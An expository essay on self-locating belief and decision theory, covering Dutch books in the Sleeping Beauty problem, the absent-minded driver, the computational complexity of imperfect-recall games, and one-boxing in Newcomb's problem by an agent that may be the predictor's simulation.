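In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) constructed another Dutch book argument for thirding, in which the bookie tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the later bet. She then has only one bet to consider in each world, so CDT and EDT agree. After learning that it is Monday, a Lewisian halfer gives heads a credence of 2/3, so she considers it fair to win $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails. If she has also taken a Sunday bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails, she loses $5 either way. A double halfer still gives heads 1/2 and refuses the Monday bet.

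Briggs's own Dutch book catches thirders who follow EDT. It uses a small positive amount ε to make each bet attractive instead of merely fair:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Monday waking | −20 + ε | +5 + ε |
| Tuesday waking | asleep | +5 + ε |
| Total | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

The Sunday bet wins Beauty 15 + 2ε if the coin lands heads and loses her 15 − ε if it lands tails. On Sunday she gives heads 1/2, so she values the bet at 1/2 × (15 + 2ε) + 1/2 × (−15 + ε) = 3ε/2 and takes it. The waking bet, offered each time she wakes, loses her 20 − ε on heads and wins her 5 + ε on tails. When she wakes, she gives heads 1/3 and expects to take this bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × (10 + 2ε) = 5ε/3 and takes it. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so with ε at $1 she loses $2 overall in both cases.

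The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both refuse the waking bet. The CDT thirder counts the gain on tails once, so she values the bet at −10/3 + ε. The EDT halfer counts it twice but gives tails a credence of only 1/2, so she values the bet at −5 + 3ε/2.

Both Dutch books follow from the price table. Ignoring ε, Beauty's waking bet in Briggs's book is equivalent to buying a $25 coupon on tails for $20, or 4/5 of its face value. In Hitchcock's, it is equivalent to selling a $20 coupon on tails for $10, or 1/2 of its face value. Each bookie trades at the price where Beauty is indifferent. Because that price differs from the break-even price of 2/3, she loses on average, and a fair bet on Sunday makes her loss the same whether the coin lands heads or tails.

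Agents with a price of 2/3 leave no such opening, and Briggs proves a general version of this. Let P(W) be the probability of a world before any adjustment for the number of wakings in it, N(W) the number of wakings, and X(W) what the bet pays at each. An agent is immune to Dutch books if she accepts a bet exactly when

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

When evaluating a bet, a CDT thirder and an EDT halfer both weight each world W by N(W), the number of wakings in it. The thirder does this through her credence, which favors worlds with more wakings, and the halfer does it through her payoffs, because she expects to take the same bet N(W) times. An EDT thirder applies the factor twice, and a CDT halfer doesn't apply it at all.

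### Wakings that differ in color

Briggs's proof that halfing protects an EDT agent assumes that Beauty has exactly the same evidence at every waking. If a trivial detail differs between wakings, the protection disappears.

In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she wakes and sees red, and is a halfer who updates only by ruling out worlds, she rules out the world with heads and blue paper on Monday, because there she would have slept through Tuesday and never seen red. Only one of the three equally likely worlds that remain has heads, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3, though the color has nothing to do with the coin. If she follows EDT, she still expects to bet the same way whichever color she sees, so she counts her purchase twice on tails. Her highest price for the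 coupon therefore rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) turns this into a sure loss. Some halfers dispute the credence of 1/3 in Technicolor Beauty, so he uses a version in which Beauty always wakes on both days. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's (black after white, white after black).

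Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. The possible sequences are white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree on 1/3 for each, and on 2/3 for the coin having landed opposite. The bookie offers one bet before the experiment and another whenever the room is white or black:

| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
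| Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The bet offered before the experiment is worth 1 on average, so everyone accepts it. In the white room, a CDT agent values the next bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, since nothing relevant distinguishes them. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room, so she loses 2 overall however the coins land. Judged in advance, always accepting the waking bet is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

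According to Conitzer, the EDT agent goes wrong by considering a biased selection of black rooms. Being in a white room rules out the sequence black then grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts the gains from her choice in black rooms but not the possible losses.

An EDT agent could avoid taking the bet by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, since someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will also expect her to be kind to people on her right. It would be even less plausible if a brain scan showed Beauty that room color plays no part in her decisions. Her choices in the two rooms don't need to be perfectly correlated for her to take the bet. If accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other by d, she values the bet at 6(1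 + d) − 8, so she takes it whenever d is above 1/3.

The argument doesn't depend on amnesia. Conitzer also describes two Beauties who share a bank account, one of whom wakes whenever the original would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They lose in the same way, though he admits that a guaranteed loss to a pair is weaker evidence of irrationality than a guaranteed loss to one person. The argument doesn't seem to apply when a choice is evidence about a lesion or a predictor's forecast rather than about another similar choice. An EDT agent might therefore try to restrict EDT to those cases, which would still let her take one box in Newcomb's problem. Conitzer doubts that anyone can state this restriction coherently.

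### When good payouts point to the right credence

CDT with thirding has so far survived every Dutch book. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("de se" means self-locating), proves that a thirder who follows CDT maximizes her expected total payout, as judged in advance, in any "additive" game. A game is additive if Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and if the difference an action makes to her total payout doesn't depend on what she does at other wakings.

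Among wakings at which Beauty has the same evidence, each contributes to her expected total in proportion to the prior probability of the coin outcome that leads to it. A thirder's credence in each waking is proportional to the same probability, so the action that looks best to her now is also the one that contributes most to the expected total.

A CDT halfer gives too little weight to wakings in worlds that have many of them. Suppose Left pays 3 at a heads waking, Right pays 2 at a tails waking, and each pays nothing otherwise. The halfer expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, so she goes Left and averages 3/2 per experiment. Always going Right would average 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. If Left paid 5 instead, always going Left would average 5/2 and beat Right, but a thirder who follows EDT would go Right. She values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, because she counts the payoffs from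 both tails wakings.

The fact that a credence of 1/3 makes the most money does not show that it is correct. That result assumes CDT, and outside additive games a bettor can lose money with a correct credence or make money with a mistaken one.

James Shaw designed a game that favors halfers. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, the whole sequence of presses earns a single payment of $100 or $200. If Beauty is a thirder who follows CDT, she gives heads a probability of only 1/5. Pressing Right now is then worth $20 more, whether she assumes she presses Left at all the other wakings or Right at all of them. So she always presses Right and gets $200. A halfer always presses Left and averages $250.

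Conitzer answers with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right on each. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Her credence should be 1/3 for each day, and halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree. If she assumes that she presses the same button on both other days, pressing Right today gains her $100, whether that button is Left or Right. A CDT agent therefore always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have given her $200.

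Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, Beauty plays the same game. On tails, she also wakes three times, but simply gets $100 each time she presses Left. Her credence in heads should be 99%, and with that credence she still presses Right. If she instead gave tails 99%, she would press Left and make more money, even though that credence is clearly wrong.

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz (2008) uses a similar comparison to defend the CDT halfer against Hitchcock's book. You and a clone each have a box. A fair coin decides whether both contain $60 or both are empty. If you open a full box, you keep the money. You pay $40 for each empty box that you or your clone opens. Whatever your clone does, opening your box gains you $10 on average, so a CDT agent opens it. Both of you therefore open your boxes, and each loses $10 on average.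 If each of you has also paid $65 for a bet that returns $140 when the boxes are empty, each loses exactly $5 however the coin lands.

Beauty's bets can have these same payoffs, with her other waking in the clone's place. Schwarz concludes that the CDT halfer's loss comes from a twin dilemma and so doesn't show that her credence is wrong. If she expects to bet at the other waking, refusing now would lower her expected result from −$5 to −$15. A reader objected that a rational person couldn't knowingly take bets that lose money overall. Schwarz replied that Beauty would refuse at both wakings if she could, but she controls only the present one.

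A thirder who follows CDT would open the box too. Both players exist however the coin lands, so SIA also gives heads a probability of 1/2, and she loses $5. Thirding protects her in Sleeping Beauty because the number of wakings depends on the coin, but it doesn't generally protect against losses from linked decisions.

To remove these complications, Conitzer considers a Beauty who cares only about the present moment and gets chocolate as soon as she makes a winning choice. Her choices at other wakings no longer matter to her, so CDT and EDT agree, and her choices directly reflect her credence. But then the halfer and the thirder each do best by their own estimate, and there is no shared total by which to tell which of them is wrong.

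### Whether belief should follow the decision rule

Briggs goes further and concludes from the Dutch books that CDT agents should be thirders and EDT agents should be halfers. The right credence in a coin toss would then depend on the right theory of choice. Briggs concedes that this mixes practical rationality with the rationality of belief, but points out that Dutch book arguments for the ordinary laws of probability do the same.

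Briggs reaches the same pairing with a measure of accuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. If Beauty gives heads a credence h at every waking, she scores (1 − h)² once on heads and h² twice on tails. Her expected total is lowest when h = 1/3, which minimizes (1 − h)² + 2h². If she instead averages over the wakings in each world, she minimizes (1 − h)² + h², which gives h = 1/2. Briggs argues that CDT agents should use the total, because being accurate at one waking doesn't cause accuracy at another. She argues that EDT agents should use the average, because they treat accuracy at one waking as conclusive evidence of the same accuracy at the others, so the total would count it too often.

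Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects choosing a credence to fit the decision rule. Few people are certain of either decision theory. If credence had to fit the decision rule, then someone who became a little more sympathetic to EDT should become a little more confident that the coin landed heads, without having learned anything about the coin. Which credence fits a given rule also depends on whether Beauty cares equally about the payoffs at all her wakings, so a change in her values could require a change in her credence. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing" an unattractive solution and is surprised that people adjust their beliefs in order to bet in a particular way when they could simply bet that way.

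Adjusting credence to suit EDT doesn't reliably prevent bad bets. The EDT halfer accepts losing bets in Conitzer's colored rooms, and DiGiovanni adds a case where the match between choices is imperfect. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of them at random if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins 1 + C dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting has a positive expected value only if C is above 9. Suppose an EDT agent doesn't update on having a jacket and cares about everyone's winnings. If she thinks that accepting raises the probability of each other person accepting by only 1/2, she will accept whenever C is above 4.5, even at values below 9, where the policy has a negative expected value.

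The same thing happens to Beauty. If buying now raises her probability of buying at the other waking by d, an EDT agent's highest price is 2/3 only if her credence in heads is (1 + d)/(3 + d). That is 1/2 when d is 1 (a perfect match), 3/7 when d is 1/2, and 1/3 when d is zero. To keep that price, she would have to change her credence in heads whenever she changed her estimate of her own consistency. It is hard to see how such a number could measure the probability that the coin landed heads.

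The price of DiGiovanni's position is that an EDT thirder remains open to Briggs's sure loss. DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likely enough to make the waking bet a good one, and has no reason to refuse it. (This assumes that her Sunday judgment doesn't bind her.)

Briggs also argues for thirding without relying on a decision rule. An irrelevant detail, such as the color of a piece of paper, shouldn't change Beauty's credence in heads. But learning the color moves a halfer from 1/2 to 1/3 if she updates only by ruling out worlds, while a thirder stays at 1/3. Briggs thinks EDT commits its followers to halfing, so the argument also counts modestly against EDT. If DiGiovanni is right that credence doesn't depend on the decision rule, the argument counts only against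 halfing.

### Current arguments that involve no bets

If betting can't settle Beauty's credence in heads, other arguments have to. Ackermans's lucid-dream argument puts that credence below 1/2 when she wakes. It is exactly 1/3 if, while dreaming, she also treats the two days as equally likely and the day as independent of the coin. She then gives 1/4 to each combination of day and coin. Waking rules out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of them with heads.

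A halfer may object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, so Beauty has the same relevant evidence on waking whether or not she has dreamed. A halfer who accepts the result for the dreamer but not for the original Beauty must therefore deny that rational credence depends only on evidence.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) rejects this "evidentialist" doctrine in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, arguing that it conflicts with compelling norms about how beliefs should change over time. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he says that halfing is the most plausible answer if there are such norms, and that thirding follows if there aren't.

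Schwarz argues for halfing by treating Beauty's amnesia as a kind of splitting. If the coin lands tails, whatever update she makes after Sunday fixes her beliefs on both Monday and Tuesday, so her Sunday state of mind has two successors. She can't meet the ideal standard of carrying all her information forward, because she will lose Monday's. Schwarz argues that the best she can do is update in the way that maximizes expected accuracy, averaged over the successors in each world. This gives a credence in heads of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis thought.

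Ackermans objects that these numbers depend on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory, which shouldn't matter. In Schwarz's version, they erase it on Monday night only if the coin landed tails. In Lewis's version, they do so however it landed, so Beauty also has two successors on heads, because she wakes on Wednesday with no memory of Monday. Averaging then halves the weight of her Monday credence in the heads world, and the best credence in heads on waking becomes 1/3. In Elga's version, they erase her memory after every waking, and the best credence is 3/7. Yet the Wednesday waking shouldn't affect her credence on Monday or Tuesday, since she knows on those days that it isn't Wednesday.

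The problem is clearer in a more extreme case where, on tails, the researchers wake Beauty on a million successive days and erase her memory each time, but from Wednesday on they tell her immediately what day it is. If they don't tell her, she is in the same position as in the original story. Under Schwarz's rule, her credence in heads should then be about 0.999998.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. The recommended credence in heads is then 1/2 in every version without dreams and still 1/3 if she dreams, so a halfer can now explain why the dream makes a difference. But on Sunday, Beauty knows that she may learn on Monday what day it is and will then update in the ordinary way. If she gives the accuracy of those later credences equal weight, the best credence in heads on waking, by the Brier score, is about 0.42. Maximizing total accuracy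 gives 1/3 whether or not she counts the later credences.

Briggs tied the choice between averages and totals to the decision rule, but Ackermans makes it from Beauty's position on Sunday, when she is just as likely to reach each of the two tails wakings as the heads one. She has no evident reason to care less about being accurate in the tails wakings, which gives her a reason to be a thirder whichever decision rule she follows. But if this argument persuades a halfer who follows EDT, the most she will pay for the tails coupon rises from 67p to 80p, and Briggs's bookie can then exploit her.

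## The absent-minded driver and credences that depend on the policy

Conitzer's result in favor of CDT with thirding covers only games in which Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes. If an agent's choices affect how often it faces the same decision, the correct self-locating credence depends on what the agent will do, so it can't work out the credence before choosing.

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar is planning his trip home. Exiting the highway at the first junction leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), exiting at the second takes him home (worth 4), and driving past both means a night in a motel (worth 1). The junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. LessWrong's page on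 the *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes the resemblance to Newcomb's problem, although there is no predictor here and only the driver's bad memory links his two choices.

### Two plans, neither of them stable

Suppose first that the driver can't randomize. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he leaves the bar planning to continue. Because his plan takes him through both junctions, when he reaches one he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Thirders and double halfers agree on this credence. But now exiting seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. He wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction.

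If he decides to exit, he can infer that he is at the first junction, because a driver who exits at junctions never reaches the second. But then he should continue, expecting to exit at the next junction and get home. A CDT driver can't settle on either plan. An EDT driver who expects to do the same at both junctions compares a payoff of 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting, and continues.

### The best policy and the credence that goes with it

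Now let the driver randomize, for example by tossing a weighted coin at each junction. Let p be his probability of continuing. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the ex ante value of the policy is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

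If the driver continues at each junction with probability p, then over many trips he reaches the first junction every time and the second in a fraction p of the trips. A thirder counts each arrival at a junction equally, so his credence that he is at the first junction is 1/(1 + p). This is 1 if he always exits, 3/5 if p is 2/3, and 1/2 if he never exits. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Leonard Savage's classical theory of expected utility requires states of the world that don't depend on the agent's acts. "I am at the second junction" is not such a state, because the driver can be there only if he continued at the first.

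He can still test a policy. He assumes that he follows it, works out his credence, and checks whether that credence gives him a reason to deviate. If it doesn't, the policy is ratifiable. For p = 2/3, a CDT thirder takes his behavior at the other junction as given and calculates:

Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

If the driver's policy is to continue with probability p = 2/3, continuing and exiting are equally good, so he has no reason to deviate. For any p, the expected payoff of continuing minus that of exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). He would rather continue if p is below 2/3 and exit if it is above, so 2/3 is the only ratifiable value.

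Passing this test shows less than it may seem to, because the driver is indifferent and the calculation gives him no reason to toss the weighted coin rather than exit. But if his indifference led him to exit at every junction, he would certainly be at the first one, and the credence of 3/5 would be wrong.

His estimate of 8/5 is also higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that he would therefore refuse 4/3 to quit at a junction, though in the bar he thought that a fair price and knew he would reach one. The estimate is higher because a thirder counts twice the drives that reach both junctions, and these are the only drives that pay anything. Under CDT, this double counting doesn't distort the comparison between exiting and continuing.

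### What EDT makes of the same road

The double counting does matter to an EDT thirder, who assumes that he follows the same policy at both junctions and considers where he would be under each policy. His value for policy p is

2V(p)/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

The 2 appears because every drive that ends at home or the motel contains two junctions, and 1 + p is the average number of junctions per drive. Dividing by 1 + p favors policies with fewer junctions per drive. The maximum is therefore at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, which is below the ex ante optimum. A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* derived this formula and objected to maximizing it, because it counts twice a payoff that the driver receives only once.

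Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend 0.53. They describe the driver's position by his final destination and the time, which gives six positions from three destinations and two times. Seeing a junction rules out the position in which he exited at the first junction and is already on the bad road. Ordinary conditionalization then gives the thirder's credence. They conclude that the driver has learned something and can reasonably change his mind. They also admit that if he could commit himself in the bar, neither policy would seem rational, because he would regret 2/3 at the junction and 0.53 looks like a mistake in the bar. If he follows their recommendation, he averages about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33.

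An EDT double halfer doesn't have this problem. He keeps the prior probability of each complete drive, because every drive includes at least one junction, so at the junction he values a policy at V(p). He chooses p = 2/3, as he did in the bar. If he followed CDT instead, he would prefer continuing to exiting at p = 2/3. His credence that he is at the first junction would be 1 − p/2 = 2/3, so continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3.

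Piccione and Rubinstein reach yet another figure, in which the driver continues with probability 4/9. Their driver is a thirder who chooses a new probability q for this junction and any later one, while keeping his credence α that he is at the first junction fixed. He maximizes

α(4q − 3q²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3q)

The best q is (7α − 3)/(6α). If he arrived with policy p, then α = 1/(1 + p) and the best q is (4 − 3p)/6. This equals p only when p = 4/9, so that is the only policy he would not want to change. He treats his choice now as settling what he will do later, as an EDT agent would, but not as evidence about what he did earlier. If he did, it would also be evidence about where he is, and the best q would again be 0.53.

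| | Settles at p | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT, double halfing | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT, thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT, thirding, location credence held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| EDT, double halfing | 2/3 | 1.33 |

As with Beauty's coupons, CDT with thirding and EDT with double halfing match the ex ante optimum. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) also finds that the solution depends on both the decision theory and the choice between halfing and thirding.

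### Is there a paradox?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue that the driver's problem contains no inconsistency. At each junction, the driver can determine only what he does there, but he knows that he will reason the same way at the other. He should therefore look for an act that is best at his current junction, holding fixed that he does the same at the other. This is the CDT test above, and p = 2/3 passes it. They repeat in *The Forgetful Passenger* that the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

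Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept these assumptions as plausible but not as the only reasonable ones. Aumann and his colleagues had described control over the other junction as a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process would convince a driver that changing his act now is a one-off and gives no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This repeats the disagreement between CDT and EDT, and both sides could agree on the driver's location credence without resolving it.

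They support their position with another version of the story. At each junction, a computer program chooses the driver's act, and he then decides whether to keep the program. If he types "N", a new program replaces it and continues with some fixed probability at this junction and any later one. Suppose the current program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If he believes he would have kept the program at any earlier junction, his credence that he is at the first is 3/5. Keeping the program is worth 8/5, while replacing it is worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 9/5. He should therefore type "N", even under CDT, because the replacement would control his later behavior. But if he always reasons this way, he replaces the program at the first junction and averages only 1 per trip. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 never gives him a reason to replace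 it.

Itzhak Gilboa proposed removing the puzzle by modelling the driver as two agents, either of whom might face the first junction. Each takes the other's behavior as given, and if both follow the same policy, they continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this changes the problem. The two agents could also agree that one always exits and the other always continues. They would then get home half the time and average 2, which a driver who can't tell the junctions apart cannot achieve.

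The CDT solution also depends on the driver having a coin. Without one, no policy is ratifiable, and Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox then appears "in full strength". They see no reason why rationality should require a driver to have a coin.

### Why the best policy passes the test

The ex ante optimum also agrees with CDT with thirding in problems other than the absent-minded driver's. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state the two credence rules for any decision problem in which an agent may forget what it knew or did. An "information set" is a group of positions that the agent can't tell apart. Both rules start from the probability of each course of events under the agent's policy.

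Generalised thirding gives a position h in the information set the credence

P(reaching h) / expected number of visits to the information set

Generalised double halfing gives a complete history z that passes through the information set the credence

P(z) / P(reaching the information set at least once)

It then divides each history's credence equally among its positions in the information set. Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced both rules under other names but did not take a firm view on which was right.

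They also proved that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent that uses generalised thirding. To see why, suppose the agent makes some act slightly more likely, by an amount ε, throughout an information set. For small ε, the ex ante value changes mainly because the agent might act differently at one position, since the effect of acting differently at two is proportional to ε². This main effect is proportional to the sum, over positions, of the probability of reaching each position times the gain from changing the act there. Dividing that sum by the expected number of visits gives the gain that a CDT thirder calculates. So if the thirder could gain by deviating, a small change to the policy would raise its ex ante value, and the policy couldn't have been optimal.

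On the two-junction road, the slope of V, 4 − 6p, equals the thirder's gain from continuing, (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), multiplied by the expected number of junctions, 1 + p. The same proof applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, because the copy then counts as another position in the information set. It does not apply if the predictor's model is only similar to the agent.

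For EDT with generalised double halfing, the proof is shorter. The agent compares policies that differ throughout the information set and ranks them in the same order as their ex ante values, so an ex ante optimal policy passes this test too. Tewolde and colleagues show that any policy ratifiable for EDT with double halfing is also ratifiable for CDT with thirding.

These results require every position to belong to exactly one information set, so they don't cover a driver who would recognize the first junction but couldn't tell at the second which one he was at. Board drops this requirement in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the CDT test.

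### Several correct credences, one for each policy

The converse is false, since a policy can be ratifiable without being any good. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) gives an example with three junctions that look the same. Exiting at the third is worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. If c is the probability of continuing, the ex ante value is 6c²(1 − c), which reaches its maximum of 8/9 at c = 2/3.

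A CDT thirder who always exits is certain, correctly, that he is at the first junction. He gets nothing by exiting and nothing by continuing, because he would then exit at the second junction. He has no reason to deviate, so always exiting is ratifiable.

A driver who continues with probability 2/3 has different credences: 9/19 for the first junction, 6/19 for the second and 4/19 for the third. Exiting is worth 4/19 × 6 = 24/19. Continuing is worth 9/19 × 4/3 + 6/19 × 2, which is also 24/19, so his policy is ratifiable too.

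| | Always exit | Continue with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in first junction | 1 | 9/19 |
| Credence in second junction | 0 | 6/19 |
| Credence in third junction | 0 | 4/19 |
| Reason to deviate under CDT | none | none |
| Ex ante value | 0 | 8/9 |

Both drivers follow the same decision theory on the same road and use the same rule for self-locating credence. Each has the correct credence for his policy. One never gets anything and the other averages 8/9, so having the correct credence and maximizing expected utility doesn't determine which of the two policies a driver should adopt.

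EDT with double halfing does rule out always exiting here, because the driver calculates that tossing a fair coin at every junction is worth 6/8. When all the agent's decisions belong to one information set, a policy is ratifiable for EDT with double halfing only if it is ex ante optimal.

With more than one information set, EDT can also endorse a worse policy. Suppose an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. Going right both times pays 2, going left both times pays 1, and one of each pays nothing. If her policy is to go left both times, she expects to go left at the second choice, so she should go left at the first. At the second choice, she correctly believes that she went left before, so she should go left again. So left-left is ratifiable, and would be even if right-right paid a million. Right-right is ratifiable by the same reasoning. CDT and EDT agree about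 both policies because she never faces the same information set twice, assuming that she doesn't treat her choice in one situation as evidence about her choice in the other.

To choose among ratifiable policies, the agent can compare their ex ante values. Aumann and his colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out. Wei Dai suggests that the driver could carry out the best plan by remembering it or working it out again at each junction. That would solve the problem, but he would then be using his prior to choose and wouldn't need a probability of being at the first junction.

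Comparing the policies by their expected value to a thirder at a junction doesn't help. On the two-junction road, this means maximizing 2V(p)/(1 + p), which again gives p = 0.53. The values aren't on the same scale, because each policy comes with its own credence and its own expected number of junctions.

### How hard it is to find a policy

Tewolde and colleagues study these problems because people may run many instances of one AI program, some in simulation, without each instance knowing what the others know. They treat the ex ante value as a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, as with 4p − 3p². The policies that are ratifiable for CDT with generalised thirding are exactly the polynomial's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where no small permitted change to the probabilities increases the value to first order. These points include the global maximum, but also lower peaks and some points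 that aren't peaks, such as always exiting on the three-junction road.

An agent can look for such a point by starting with any policy and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises its ex ante value. The 2023 paper shows that finding one to high precision is complete for the complexity class CLS (Continuous Local Search), at least when a lower bound is known for how often the agent visits each information set it might reach. CLS contains problems that such gradual improvement can solve, though it may take a very long time. The 2024 paper shows that a coarser approximation takes only polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm.

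Finding the best policy is harder. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard, even with a single information set. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them. Deciding whether some policy that is ratifiable for EDT with double halfing reaches a given value is also NP-hard. If the number of acts at each information set has a fixed limit, finding such a ratifiable policy, whatever its value, is complete for PLS, a class that contains CLS and is probably larger.

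Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. CDT makes it easier to find a policy that the agent has no reason to abandon, but that policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Deciding whether a CDT agent has a ratifiable policy above a given ex ante value is again NP-hard.

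## One-boxing because you might be the predictor's simulation

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has no doubt about where it is, but that version doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecasts. One natural possibility is that the predictor runs a copy of the agent and watches what the copy does. The agent is then in much the same position as the absent-minded driver, because it faces the same decision in two places and can't tell which one it is in. If it is in the simulation, its choice has an ordinary causal effect on whether the million goes into the opaque box, so even CDT may recommend one-boxing.

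### How the choice could fill the box

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), defines "you" as anything that can predict your future behavior. He points out that people can base a choice on anything in their minds. Someone might count the letters in the names of an old summer camp, a counselor and a candy bar, and take one box because the total is odd. Aaronson argues that a predictor able to foresee this could foresee anything else about the person, so it must be running a simulation detailed enough to be a second copy of them. You can't prove that you are the original by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same.

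In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) says that philosophers seem to have overlooked how the predictor gets its accuracy, and that he would otherwise find the case for two-boxing convincing. The only plausible way he can see to predict so accurately is to measure the agent's brain and simulate its thinking. If consciousness depends on how something works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious, and the agent couldn't know that it wasn't the simulation.

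Neal thinks this also answers the argument about a friend who can see inside the box and would advise taking both. If the agent is a simulation, the friend may not exist, and if he does exist and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. That last claim seems right only if the friend might be simulated too. A friend who knew he was in the real room, looking at a box already full or empty, would still advise taking both.

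Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and assume for now that the simulation wants the real agent to get as much money as possible. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is real.

Gain from one-boxing (CDT) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

When the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, both positions certainly exist, so halfers and thirders agree that s is 1/2. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the gain is then $499,500. The gain is positive whenever s is above 1/1001. Unlike the driver, the agent doesn't need to know what it will do in the other position, because the gain is the same either way.

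This argument does not require the choice to affect the past. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) later described the agent and its simulation as two entities "tethered together" that share common interests. The argument within CDT relies on the common interests but not on the tethering, because CDT evaluates the choice in each position by what it causes from there.

### A predictor that simulates half the time

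The 75% accurate predictor that Cooper and colleagues describe might work by tossing a fair coin to decide how to make its forecast. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random, with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent once and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. It is always right on tails and right half the time on heads. As in Sleeping Beauty, the agent faces the decision once on heads and twice on tails, and the two main answers to that problem give different credences:

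| | Heads, real | Tails, real | Tails, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

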